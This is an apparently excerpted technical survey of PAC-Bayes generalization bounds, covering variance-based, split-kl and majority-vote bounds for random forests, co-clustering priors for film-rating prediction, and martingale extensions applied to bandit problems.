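| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | 0.111 | 0.242 | 0.264 |

The variance-based bound was tighter by 0.013 and 0.016 on the two larger data sets and looser by 0.022 on the smallest. On synthetic data it was also tighter, except with fewer than about 1,000 examples, where the terms that shrink like 1/m dominate. These gains are modest, but the possible gain grows with the sample. At a divergence of 18, its penalty ranged from about 0.3 to 2.5 times that of PAC-Bayes-kl, depending on the loss, the variance and the number of examples. As the sample grows, the worst ratio falls towards 1.2 and the best towards zero.

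### Using squares instead of the variance

Estimating the variance separately makes the bound looser. Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj avoided this step in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019), which uses the average squared loss. For a loss of at most b and a γ between 0 and 1/b fixed in advance,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + [(−γb − ln(1−γb))/(γb²)]·Ŝ(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(γm),

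where Ŝ(ρ) is the average squared loss on the sample under ρ. The loss has no lower limit. In practice the user tries γ = 1/(2b), 1/(4b) and so on, with a union bound over this short grid. Together with a standard Bernstein inequality, the result implies a version of the empirical Bernstein inequality with slightly worse constants.

For the classifier with 2% mistakes, this bound gives 0.039, like PAC-Bayes-kl, because on the zero-one loss the formula is a slightly loosened version of Catoni's bound, with γ = 1 − e^(−β). For the loss near 0.5, it gives 0.560, the worst result so far, because the average squared loss is about 0.25 even though the variance is tiny. Subtracting 0.5 from every loss reduces the average square to 0.0025 and the bound to 0.507, the best result for this example that doesn't require knowing the range in advance. But the user must choose the number to subtract without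 looking at the sample.

If no constant works, the user can subtract the loss of a reference predictor on the same example. The difference, called the excess loss, has a small mean and variance when the two predictors mostly make the same mistakes.

### Splitting a loss into coin flips

For the zero-one loss, the excess loss is 1 if only the hypothesis is wrong, −1 if only the reference is wrong, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. PAC-Bayes-kl handles this badly because it ignores how often the middle value occurs. The split-kl inequality by Wu and Seldin treats the two kinds of disagreement as separate coin flips. More generally, they pick a value μ inside the range [a,b] of the loss and write

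loss = μ + max(0, loss − μ) − max(0, μ − loss).

Once the parts of the loss above and below μ are each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, PAC-Bayes-kl gives an upper limit for the part above and a lower limit for the part below. The term ln(2√m/δ) becomes ln(4√m/δ) because both limits must hold at once. If the loss has three values and μ is the middle one, each rescaled part is either 0 or 1, the case in which the binary kl is tightest.

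Suppose that, on 10,000 examples, the excess loss is 1 on 2% of them, −1 on 3% and 0 on the rest, so that it averages −0.01, and that the divergence is 50. PAC-Bayes-kl, after rescaling, bounds the expected excess loss by 0.098, PAC-Bayes-split-kl by 0.024 and Unexpected Bernstein by 0.019. Split-kl is looser than Unexpected Bernstein here because it bounds the frequencies of 1 and −1 separately, so their margins of error add up, while Unexpected Bernstein bounds their combined effect.

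Split-kl has the advantage when nearly all the disagreements go one way. Wu and Seldin simulated single averages of 100 values of −1, 0 or 1, without a posterior. When 99% of the non-zero values were 1, split-kl was clearly the tightest at about 60% zeros. In this case, if the sample frequencies match the probabilities exactly, the bound exceeds the average by 0.14 for split-kl, 0.21 for both kl and Unexpected Bernstein, and 0.31 for Empirical Bernstein. With equal numbers of 1s and −1s, kl was tightest when there were no zeros, and split-kl and Unexpected Bernstein stayed close together as zeros became common.

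The advantage mostly disappeared when Wu and Seldin moved to PAC-Bayes bounds for linear classifiers on UCI and similar data sets. Over 20 runs per data set, PAC-Bayes-kl, Unexpected Bernstein and split-kl performed comparably. All three used priors learned from part of the data, and Wu and Seldin believe these priors made the divergence too small for the fast rate to matter much.

The original split is tight only for losses with up to three values. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any finite set of values b₀ < b₁ < … < b_K. The loss equals b₀ plus a sum of K steps, where the j-th step has height b_j − b_(j−1) and counts only if the loss is at least b_j. Because each step either counts or doesn't, PAC-Bayes-kl can bound it, with ln(2K√m/δ) as the logarithmic term. For two values this is PAC-Bayes-kl, and for three it is the original split-kl. Having 100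 steps instead of one adds only 4.6 to the numerator of C, but the bound still adds up the unlucky case for every step.

The following table compares the families on the two main examples, the classifier with 2% mistakes and the loss near 0.5.

| Bound | 2% mistakes | Loss near 0.5 | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester | 0.074 | 0.554 | Simple formulas |
| PAC-Bayes-λ, best λ | 0.042 | 0.582 | Finding a posterior |
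| Catoni, β = 1 | 0.040 | 0.628 | Loss and divergence roughly known in advance |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 0.039 | 0.554 | Certifying a zero-one loss |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.050 | 0.520 | Low variance, large sample |
| Unexpected Bernstein | 0.039 | 0.560, or 0.507 after subtracting 0.5 | Losses that are mostly near zero |
| Split-kl | 0.039 | 0.524 with μ = 0.5 | Losses with a few values |

### Very small samples

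With a few dozen examples, the alternative to a PAC-Bayes bound is to set some data aside as a test set. Foong and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial problems with one input, two classes and as few as 30 examples. To find out how tight the bounds could be in principle, they trained a neural network on 80,000 such problems to choose the prior and posterior that minimize each bound. They measured the average bound on 1,024 new problems with δ = 0.1.

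PAC-Bayes-kl was the loosest. Catoni's bound was almost the same as a bound whose convex function the network had learned, and both nearly reached the theoretical limit. With 40% of the data used to build the prior, they were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound, which is the kl inequality for a single hypothesis. The tightest guarantee came from training on 40% of the data and applying the exact binomial distribution to the number of mistakes on the other 60%. For one mistake on 18 test examples, this gives a bound of 0.20, compared with 0.24 from the Chernoff bound.

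Foong and colleagues trace part of this gap to the proof template. When ρ = π, a PAC-Bayes bound is in effect a test-set bound, but the template can at best match the Chernoff version, which is looser than the exact one. Predictors trained for the PAC-Bayes bounds could learn from all 30 examples, however, and with the same 40% split they had about half the true error of those trained for the test-set bound, even though the test-set bound was tighter.

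### A learnable class without a useful bound

A PAC-Bayes bound can also be too loose to be useful, however much data there is. Take classifiers that compare one measurement between 0 and 1 with a threshold. In his monograph, Catoni shows how to compute PAC-Bayes bounds for these classifiers with a uniform prior over thresholds. All thresholds in the same gap between two neighbouring training points classify the sample identically, so the posterior can spread over the whole gap without changing the fit. The divergence from the prior is then log(1/ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the gap. If all the data lie in a tiny interval around the correct threshold, the gap is tiny too, so the divergence is huge even though the learner may predict very well.

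A prior concentrated on that interval would solve the problem in this case. But Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that for any algorithm that learns this class, there is a distribution for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large, even though some threshold classifies that distribution perfectly. This remains true even if the prior may depend on the unknown distribution, because the same prior must be used for every sample while the posterior changes with the sample. Yet the class is easy to learn, since the number of examples a learner needs to get an error below ε is proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε.

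According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that Livni and Moran had used a bound far from the tightest available. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's PAC-Bayes-kl bound can also fail. This is plausible, since that bound contains the same divergence and guarantees little when the divergence is large. Their result doesn't cover priors built from part of the sample, though. A learner can train a threshold on half the data, use it as both prior and posterior, and use the other half to bound its loss with a divergence of zero.

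### Unbounded losses and betting

Most of the bounds above need a loss with a known range. For a loss with no upper limit, such as squared error, the average of exp(f) in the proof can be infinite. Alquier's tutorial covers two solutions. One uses moments, such as the average of the squared loss, which can be finite even when the average of exp(f) is infinite. The other replaces the loss with a robust version that limits the influence of extreme values.

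Other researchers have changed the proof itself. Wu and colleagues mention work on divergences other than KL, as well as bounds that Jang and colleagues derived in 2023 with tools from online learning. These bounds rest on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, example by example, that the average loss differs from a proposed value. If the proposed value is right, the game is fair and, by Markov's inequality, the gambler's money exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. A proposed value can therefore be ruled out if the gambler's money exceeds 1/δ. For a PAC-Bayes bound, the money replaces exp(f) and is averaged over hypotheses under the prior. Because the gambler can adjust the stakes as the losses come in, no trade-off parameter such as β or γ has to be fixed in advance.

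## What do the bounds say about clustering and voting ensembles?

Computing a PAC-Bayes bound requires a prior that suits the hypotheses. Seldin and Naftali Tishby designed one for clustering that makes the KL divergence mainly a measure of how much information the clusters keep about their objects. Seldin later worked on weighted votes, which turn a randomized classifier into a deterministic one. That analysis has to account for errors that cancel out.

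### Clustering as prediction

Whether a clustering is good depends on what it is for. In *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Co-clustering and Beyond*, Seldin and Tishby (2010) give the example of blocks that can be sorted by shape or by colour. Neither is more correct, but sorting by shape is more useful for packing the blocks into a box. Seldin and Tishby therefore judge a clustering by how well it predicts unseen data.

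In the main example of co-clustering, the rows of the table are viewers, the columns are films and the entries are ratings from one to five stars, most of them missing. The learner puts each viewer into one of K₁ clusters and each film into one of K₂ clusters. This divides the table into K₁K₂ cells, each of which gets a single rating. To predict a viewer's rating of a film, the learner looks up the rating of the cell that contains the pair. A table with only one cell gives a reliable estimate of the typical rating but fits individual viewers badly. If every viewer and every film has its own cluster, the learner can reproduce all the known ratings but learns nothing about the missing ones.

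A hypothesis here assigns every viewer and every film to a cluster and gives a rating for each cell. The posterior can leave the assignments uncertain by giving each viewer x a probability q(c|x) of belonging to cluster c, and likewise for films.

### From counting to mutual information

Viewers have no natural positions in space, so a Gaussian prior like the one used for real-valued weights would make little sense. Seldin and Tishby count possibilities instead. Take N viewers. Their prior picks a grouping in three stages, giving equal weight to every option at each stage:

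- the number of clusters K, for which there are N options;
- the sizes of the clusters, for which there are at most N^(K−1) options;
- the assignment of viewers to clusters of those sizes, for which there are at most exp(N·H(sizes)) options.

H(sizes) is the entropy of the fractions of viewers in each cluster, so it is largest when the clusters are equally big. With four viewers, for example, there are six ways to put two in each of two clusters, but only four ways to put three in the first and one in the second. Each uneven grouping therefore gets more prior weight. Multiplying the options and taking the logarithm gives

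ln(1/π(h)) ≤ N·H(sizes) + K ln N.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(1/π(h)) under the posterior, minus the posterior's entropy. Write H(C) for the entropy of the cluster probabilities averaged over all viewers. Because entropy is a concave function, the average of H(sizes) is at most H(C). The posterior draws each viewer's cluster independently, so its entropy is the sum of the viewers' individual entropies, or N·H(C|X), where H(C|X) is their average. Subtracting this leaves

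KL(ρ‖π) ≤ N·I(X;C) + K ln N, where I(X;C) = H(C) − H(C|X).

I(X;C), the mutual information between viewers and clusters, measures how much knowing the viewer reveals about the cluster. It is zero if all viewers have the same cluster probabilities, and ln K if every viewer belongs with certainty to one of K equally large clusters.

Films add the same two terms, and the choice among five possible ratings adds ln 5 per cell. With subscripts 1 for viewers and 2 for films, the total is

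KL(ρ‖π) ≤ N₁I₁ + N₂I₂ + K₁ ln N₁ + K₂ ln N₂ + K₁K₂ ln 5.

Putting this into the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality gives the co-clustering bound. The mutual information usually dominates because it is multiplied by the number of viewers or films, while the next two terms contain only the logarithms of these numbers. For 943 viewers sorted into 13 equal clusters, for instance, the assignments contribute 2,419, and the number and sizes of the clusters contribute 89.

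Knowing the right number and sizes of the clusters in advance could remove at most the 89. Reducing the 2,419 would take knowledge of which viewers belong together. The same pattern holds for decision trees, for which Seldin and Tishby suggest a prior with ln(1/π(h)) = (d+1) ln 2 + 2^d ln 2 for a tree of depth d. At depth 10, the first term, which comes from not knowing the depth, is 7.6, and the second, which comes from the number of trees of that depth, is 710. A prior that covers all depths, or all numbers of clusters, therefore makes ln(1/π(h)) only slightly larger than a prior built for the right value would.

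### Predicting film ratings

Seldin and Tishby tested the method on MovieLens 100K, which contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 viewers. They trained on 80% of the ratings, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results over five such splits. The training ratings filled only 5% of the table of viewers and films. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in stars between the predicted and actual ratings. The best result they cite from other researchers was 0.73, and their own earlier clustering method, which looked for the shortest description of the data, had reached 0.72 in 2007.

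The new algorithm looks for the posterior that minimises

β·m·L̂(ρ) + N₁I₁ + N₂I₂,

where β sets the weight of the fit. It updates the viewers' cluster probabilities, then the films', then the rating of each cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. It may stop at a local minimum, so they ran it from ten random starting points and kept the best solution.

With 13 clusters of viewers and 6 of films, the algorithm reached an error of 0.72, matching the 2007 method. It did as well with 50 clusters on each side, and even with 283, which makes 80,089 cells for 80,000 training ratings. In all three cases the best predictions came at about the same mutual information, roughly 1.1 or more for viewers and 0.8 or more for films. The user therefore doesn't have to know the right number of clusters, because the penalty keeps the learner from fully using unnecessary ones. The user still has to set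 β, whose best value was close to 1 with 13 and 6 clusters and about 0.5 with 283 on each side.

In principle, one could also use the bound to choose β, but this worked poorly here. With 13 and 6 clusters the bound was about 1.25 stars, which is informative when the largest possible error is 4, but it was lowest when all viewers and films were in one cluster. In a rough calculation with mutual information values of 1.1 and 0.8, the divergence is at most 2,642, of which 2,383 comes from the mutual information. At the best solution's training error of 0.67 stars and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.11 stars. A single cluster has a training error of 0.89, but its divergence is only about 16, so its bound is 0.93. Clustering reduces the training error by 0.22 stars but increases the penalty by more.

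Seldin and Tishby therefore recommend choosing β by cross-validation. The theory gives the form of the penalty, but its weight has to be set using the data. The reported 0.72 comes from curves of test error against β, so a user who chooses β without seeing the test set may do slightly worse.

### Tables of counts and larger tables

Some tables contain counts instead of ratings, such as how often each word occurs in each document. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Density Estimation with Application to Co-clustering*, Seldin and Tishby (2009) treat the task for these tables as predicting new co-occurrences. They extend the PAC-Bayes bound from a loss with two values to a distribution over finitely many outcomes, with the bound for classification as a special case.

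Earlier co-clustering methods for such tables maximised the mutual information between word clusters and document clusters. Splitting a cluster never lowers this quantity, so maximising it provides no reason to stop splitting. The PAC-Bayes analysis adds a penalty for the mutual information between words and their clusters, and between documents and theirs. A finer clustering is then justified only if it provides enough extra information about which words go with which documents to outweigh the added penalty.

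The number of cells is the product of the numbers of clusters along each dimension, so it becomes a problem when a table has many dimensions. Seldin and Tishby suggest clustering in stages. For example, a stretch of eight amino acids in a protein has 25.6 billion possible values, but a pair has only 400. If the learner sorts the pairs into 20 clusters, two neighbouring clusters again have 400 combinations and cover four amino acids. Clustering these combinations and pairing the results covers all eight. The penalty in the bound depends on the small tables at each stage, not on the 25.6 billion combinations.

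### From random draws to a vote

A randomized classifier can give the same case different labels if it is run twice. The weighted majority vote avoids this by predicting the label with the most posterior weight. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, work this way, usually with equal weights. The vote uses the same ρ as the randomized classifier, but its error rate can be quite different, so it needs its own bound.

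The simplest one follows from Markov's inequality. Let W be the total weight of the hypotheses that are wrong on a randomly drawn example. The average of W over examples is L(ρ), the error rate of the randomized classifier. If the vote is wrong, W must be at least 1/2, because a correct label with more than half of the weight would have won. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most L(ρ) divided by 1/2, so

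L(vote) ≤ 2L(ρ).

This is the first-order bound, which is so old that John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor called it "the folk theorem". Any PAC-Bayes bound on L(ρ) turns it into a guarantee the user can compute.

The factor of two is sometimes necessary. Suppose that voters holding exactly half of the weight are wrong on 20% of the examples, and that every voter is right on the rest. The randomized classifier then has an error rate of 10%, while the vote has one of 20% if every tie is broken incorrectly. In practice, though, voting usually reduces the error, because when one voter is wrong the others often outvote it. L(ρ) doesn't reflect this because it averages the voters' individual error rates, regardless of whether they make the same mistakes.

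### How often two voters are wrong together

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, apply Markov's inequality to W² instead of W. W is the probability that a hypothesis drawn from ρ is wrong on the example, so W² is the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently are both wrong on it. Its average over examples is the expected tandem loss, written T(ρ) here. Since W ≥ 1/2 means W² ≥ 1/4,

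L(vote) ≤ 4T(ρ).

To estimate T(ρ) from data, they treat each pair of hypotheses as a single hypothesis that makes a mistake only if both members do. The divergence between the posterior and prior over pairs is 2KL(ρ‖π), so PAC-Bayes-kl applies with twice the usual divergence.

The tandem bound is lower than the first-order bound when T(ρ) is less than half of L(ρ), meaning that when one randomly drawn voter is wrong, a second one is also wrong less than half the time. With only two classes, T(ρ) equals L(ρ) minus half the rate at which two voters disagree. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so unlabelled data can help. But Masegosa and colleagues expect it to help only when the number of unlabelled examples is at least about the square of the number of labelled ones.

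Markov's inequality ignores how tightly W clusters around its mean. The Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality uses the variance of W, which is T(ρ) − L(ρ)², and gives a bound that is never worse than 4T(ρ). If L(ρ) is below 1/2,

L(vote) ≤ (T(ρ) − L(ρ)²) / (T(ρ) − L(ρ) + 1/4).

Researchers had known this bound since 2007, but the unknown quantities in its denominator make it hard to estimate tightly and to minimise. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, removed them from the denominator by subtracting a number μ below 1/2 from W before squaring:

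L(vote) ≤ (T(ρ) − 2μL(ρ) + μ²) / (1/2 − μ)².

Setting μ = 0 gives the tandem bound. The best choice, μ = (L(ρ)/2 − T(ρ)) / (1/2 − L(ρ)), gives exactly the Chebyshev–Cantelli bound. The user can try every μ on the same data without weakening the guarantee.

### Three voters

Suppose three equally weighted voters choose between two classes, and each is wrong on 10% of cases. The first-order bound is 0.2 regardless of how their errors are related.

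The vote is wrong when at least two of the three voters are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 if their errors are independent. The tandem loss T(ρ) is the probability that two voters drawn at random, with replacement, are both wrong. With probability 1/3 they are the same voter, who is wrong 10% of the time. Otherwise they are different voters, who are both wrong 1% of the time. T(ρ) is therefore 0.04, and the tandem bound is 0.16.

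If the three voters are identical, voting leaves the error at 0.1. T(ρ) is then also 0.1, so the tandem bound is 0.4, twice the first-order bound.

| Voters, each wrong on 10% of cases | Error of the vote | First-order | Tandem | Chebyshev–Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, independent errors | 0.028 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.158 |
| 3, identical | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| 3, never wrong together | 0 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.127 |
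| 100, independent errors | almost 0 | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.006 |

With three voters, the Chebyshev–Cantelli bound improves little on the tandem bound. Its advantage is large with many independent voters, because W then hardly varies. As the number of voters grows, the tandem bound can't fall below 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, while the Chebyshev–Cantelli bound approaches zero. But trees trained on the same data are far from independent.

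### Random forests

Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on forests of 100 trees, using 17 data sets with roughly 3,000 to 70,000 examples. Each tree trains on a random sample, drawn with replacement, that leaves out about a third of the training data. The left-out examples provide an estimate of the tree's loss, and the PAC-Bayes proof still works because the tree is independent of them. A separate 20% of the data served only to measure the forest's test error.

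With equal weights, the tandem bound was the tightest on five data sets and the first-order bound on eleven. Both bounds exceeded 1 on the remaining data set, Protein. The following table shows four typical results.

| Data set | Test error of the forest | First-order | Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.396 | 0.359 |
| Sensorless | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| USPS | 0.038 | 0.372 | 0.422 |
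| Adult | 0.169 | 0.452 | 0.579 |

On Adult, the trees share so many mistakes that their tandem loss (0.121) is more than half their average error (0.209). On USPS, the tandem loss (0.069) is less than half the average error (0.157), but the tandem bound is still looser because the tandem loss is estimated from less data. A pair of trees can only be evaluated on examples left out of both trees' training samples, about a ninth of the training data. For USPS this meant as few as 916 examples per pair, compared with at least 2,669 per tree. Training each tree on a sample half as large leaves more examples for evaluation. This tightened the tandem bound on most data sets, usually with little loss of accuracy, and made it the tightest bound on six.

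Neither bound is close to the test error. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, even the tandem bound is more than eleven times too high. But the two bounds differ much more when the learner uses them to choose the trees' weights. Minimising the first-order bound puts nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees, so the forest loses the benefit of voting. On MNIST, this raised the test error from 0.031 to 0.160, although the bound fell. Minimising the tandem bound spread the weight over many trees and gave an error of 0.032. Minimising the first-order bound raised the test error on every data set except Mushroom, where no forest made any test errors. Minimising the tandem bound changed the test error little, and in some cases slightly reduced it. So a bound can be tighter for a given forest and still be a worse training objective.

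Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with their new bounds. For random forests, the Chebyshev–Cantelli version was about as tight as the tandem bound and usually led to similar accuracy. They also tried a version that estimates the average of (W − μ)² directly, using a new inequality that is tighter when the variance is low. This version often produced more accurate forests, but its bound was consistently looser, mainly because of the union bound needed to tune its other parameters.

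The Chebyshev–Cantelli bound did better on ensembles that mixed different kinds of classifiers, such as decision trees, logistic regression and nearest neighbours, where it was usually tighter than the tandem bound. Weights chosen by minimising any of the second-order bounds nearly always did better than equal weights, while minimising the first-order bound gave almost the same results as picking the single best classifier.

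## What if each observation depends on earlier ones?

The bounds so far need independent examples, but a learner that chooses what to observe doesn't get them. In *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) give the example of a web page that shows each visitor one advertisement from a pool. If an advertisement gets a few early clicks, the page shows it more often, so the first visitors influence what the learner learns from later ones. PAC-Bayes bounds can still hold for such data, provided that the mean of each observation, given all the earlier ones, equals the quantity being estimated.

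### A betting game

Suppose a gambler bets 1 on the first flip of a fair coin, then bets 2 on the second flip after a win and nothing after a loss. The amount won or lost on the second flip depends on the first, but its mean is zero either way. A sequence is called a martingale difference sequence if each term has mean zero given all the terms before it. Its running total, here the gambler's net winnings, is a martingale. The gambler makes no profit on average over a fixed number of flips, however the stakes are set.

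The standard proof fails at the step that replaces the mean of a product with the product of the means. Call the gambler's two results Z₁ and Z₂. The means of exp(Z₁) and exp(Z₂) are 1.54 and 2.38, which multiply to 3.67. But the mean of the product, exp(Z₁ + Z₂), is 5.30, because the gambler bets more after a win.

The repair is to take the rounds one at a time, starting with the last. Given the first m−1 results, only exp(λZ_m) is still random. Hoeffding's lemma requires only that Z_m has mean zero and lies in a known range. If that range has width c_m, the mean of exp(λZ_m) given the past is at most exp(λ²c_m²/8), whatever the past was. We can therefore take this factor out of the average, which leaves the same problem with one round fewer. Repeating this for every round gives

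E[exp(λM_m)] ≤ exp(λ²(c₁² + … + c_m²)/8), where M_m = Z₁ + … + Z_m.

Independent data would give the same limit. For the gambler, with λ = 1 and widths of 2 and 4, it is 12.2.

In learning, each hypothesis h has its own martingale, where Z_i(h) is the difference between L(h) and the loss of h on example i. These martingales depend on each other because they all use the same data, and there may be infinitely many of them. The proof treats them like an infinite class with independent data, because conditioning on the past of all the other martingales doesn't change the calculation for a single hypothesis. In the 2012 journal version of their work on martingales, Seldin and colleagues therefore bound uncountably many interdependent martingales with one inequality.

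Earlier PAC-Bayes work handled only limited kinds of dependence. In *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits*, Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) explain that Ralaivola and colleagues (2010) split a dependent sample into nearly independent subsets. The number of subsets then replaces the number of examples in the bound, so the method doesn't help when every observation depends on all earlier ones.

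The martingale argument doesn't cover every kind of dependence either. It fails for m copies of one coin flip, because the first loss determines the rest.

### Three versions of the bound

Write M_m(ρ) for the average of M_m(h) under ρ. The Hoeffding–Azuma version uses only the ranges. With probability at least 1−δ, for all ρ at once,

|M_m(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/λ + λ(c₁² + … + c_m²)/8.

The user must fix λ and the widths in advance, although a grid of λ values again comes close to the best choice.

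The kl version applies when the losses lie between 0 and 1 and each hypothesis's mean loss, given the past, is the same in every round. Seldin and colleagues proved that Maurer's replacement of losses with independent coin flips also works for such losses, by replacing the losses one at a time from last to first. The calculation for coin flips then carries over, so PAC-Bayes-kl holds for this dependent data in the same form, including the ln(2√m/δ) term.

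The Bernstein version uses the variance. It starts from the fact that e^x ≤ 1 + x + (e−2)x² whenever x ≤ 1. With x = λZ_i, the middle term has mean zero given the past, so only the variance of Z_i remains. If no |Z_i| exceeds C and λ is at most 1/C, then with probability at least 1−δ, for all ρ at once,

|M_m(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/λ + (e−2)λV_m(ρ),

where V_m(ρ) adds up the variances of the Z_i, each given the past, and averages the total under ρ.

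Suppose that 10,000 differences lie between −1 and 1, the divergence is 5 and δ is 0.05. With the best λ, the Hoeffding–Azuma version limits the average difference to 0.042. If each difference has a variance of 0.01 given the past, the Bernstein version limits it to 0.005. If the variance is 1, the largest possible, the Bernstein limit is 0.050, slightly worse than the Hoeffding–Azuma limit. The gain from the Bernstein version therefore depends on having a good upper limit on the variance.

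### Seeing only the chosen reward

In a bandit problem, the learner has K actions with unknown average rewards. In each of m rounds, it picks one action and sees only that action's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The regret of a round is the expected reward of the best action minus that of the action picked. A learner with low total regret rarely picks bad actions, so it has few observations of them. But a PAC-Bayes bound requires a sample on which the learner can evaluate every hypothesis.

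Importance weighting gives every action a recorded value in each round, although the learner plays only one action. If the learner plays action a with probability q and receives a reward, it records the reward divided by q for action a and zero for every other action. Given the past, the mean of the recorded value for a is q times the expected reward divided by q, which equals the expected reward. After m rounds, every action has m recorded values, and their deviations from that action's expected reward form a martingale difference sequence.

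The drawback is that the recorded values have high variance when the learner rarely plays an action. If an action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the learner plays it 10% of the time, the recorded value is 5 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the others, with a variance of 2.25. If the learner plays it 1% of the time, the value is 50 or 0 and the variance is 24.75. When the learner plays each action with probability at least ε, the recorded values can be as large as 1/ε, but their variance is also at most 1/ε. The range-based penalty on the average reward is therefore of order 1/(ε√m), while the Bernstein penalty is of order 1/√(εm). At ε = 0.01, the first is of order 100/√m and the second is of order 10/√m.

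Exploring more reduces this penalty but wastes rounds on bad actions. Seldin and colleagues analysed learners that play action a with probability (1−Kε)ρ(a) + ε, where ρ is a Gibbs distribution that favours actions with high recorded rewards. The well-known EXP3 algorithm is one of these. Exploration adds at most Kε to the regret per round. Balancing this against the range-based penalty gives ε = K^(−1/2)·m^(−1/4) and a total regret of order K^(1/2)·m^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the 2011 report that introduced the approach, a less favourable ε gave K^(3/4)·m^(3/4). With the Bernstein penalty, the best ε is K^(−2/3)·m^(−1/3), and the total regret is of order K^(1/3)·m^(2/3).

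These bounds were worse than the best known at the time. Audibert and Bubeck had shown in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee a worst-case regret below the order of √(Km), and that EXP3 comes within a factor of √(ln K) of this limit.

| Bound | Order of total regret | With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, range-based | K^(1/2)·m^(3/4) | 3,162 |
| PAC-Bayes, Bernstein | K^(1/3)·m^(2/3) | 1,000 |
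| Best possible | √(Km) | 316 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Including them at δ = 0.05 raises the Bernstein bound to about 14,000, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 10,000 in 10,000 rounds.

In *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits*, Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) acknowledge that existing bandit bounds were already nearly optimal and present bandits as a test case for their new inequality. They use a uniform prior over the K actions, so the divergence is at most ln K and the prior gives no advantage. They attribute the gap between their bound and the existing ones to their limit on the variance of the estimated regret. This limit is 2/ε per round for every learner in the family, but they conjecture that about 2K would be enough for EXP3.

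Their experiment supported the conjecture. With two actions that paid off 50% and 60% of the time, the variance of EXP3 was reasonably close to 2K per round. For roughly the first two million rounds, EXP3's regret was about the same as or lower than that of UCB1, a standard algorithm. After that, UCB1 did better. A follow-up paper in 2013 used a finer analysis of the variance to prove a regret bound of order √(Km) for EXP3, ignoring logarithmic factors. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, a survey by Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), leaves open whether that analysis can be combined with PAC-Bayes.

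In the survey's own tests of learning in real time, with 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, every proven PAC-Bayes regret bound was more than ten times the actual regret and worse than the trivial limit. Learners whose exploration rates were set by the bounds also had much higher regret than EXP3 and UCB1. EXP3's regret was about 415, while the PAC-Bayes bound would be about 4,500 even if the conjecture about EXP3's variance were proved.

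### Paying for the context

The prior becomes useful when the learner also sees a context before each action, such as the town from which someone visits a web page. With N contexts and K actions there are K^N ways to assign one action to each context. Seldin, Auer and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits*, treat such a rule as a grouping of contexts by action and reuse the prior from co-clustering. The divergence is then at most

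N·I(S;A) + K ln N + K ln K,

where I(S;A) is the mutual information between contexts and actions under the learner's policy, with all contexts given equal weight.

With 10,000 towns and 20 advertisements, a uniform prior over all rules allows a divergence of up to 29,957. Under the co-clustering prior, a policy that ignores the town has a mutual information of zero and a divergence of at most 244, while a policy with a mutual information of 0.5 has a divergence of at most 5,244. A site can therefore record the town rather than only the country, and the bound gets much worse only if the policy uses the extra detail.

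The closest competitor was EXP4.P, which Beygelzimer and colleagues published in 2011 for rewards that an adversary may choose. Its regret bound for this problem is of order √(KmN ln K). This bound is better when the best policy depends on all the context, because the PAC-Bayes bound again grows like m^(2/3). The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter for small m when the context is mostly irrelevant and N is much larger than K. The PAC-Bayes algorithm also needs far less computation, since its steps per round are proportional to K instead of K^(N+1).

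The advantage is mostly in how the bound grows, since its actual values are large. Seldin and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 contexts, 20 actions and 4 million rounds. In that setting, with their recommended ε, the term containing the divergence exceeds 0.3 per round even for a policy that ignores the context.

### Learning from old records

The bounds work much better when the data already exist. In an offline bandit problem, someone else has chosen the actions with known probabilities, as in a clinical trial that assigned treatments at random. The learner looks for a new policy with a guaranteed minimum reward and no longer has to give up reward to explore.

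Suppose the records cover 1,000 rounds in which all 10 actions were equally likely, and the learner settles on one action with an estimated reward of 0.8. With a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding–Azuma version guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.29, the Bernstein version 0.41 and the kl version 0.48. The first two figures assume that the user picks the best λ in advance. To use the kl version, the learner multiplies the recorded rewards by ε, here 0.1, so that they lie between 0 and 1. This brings their average close to zero, where the binary kl is most effective.

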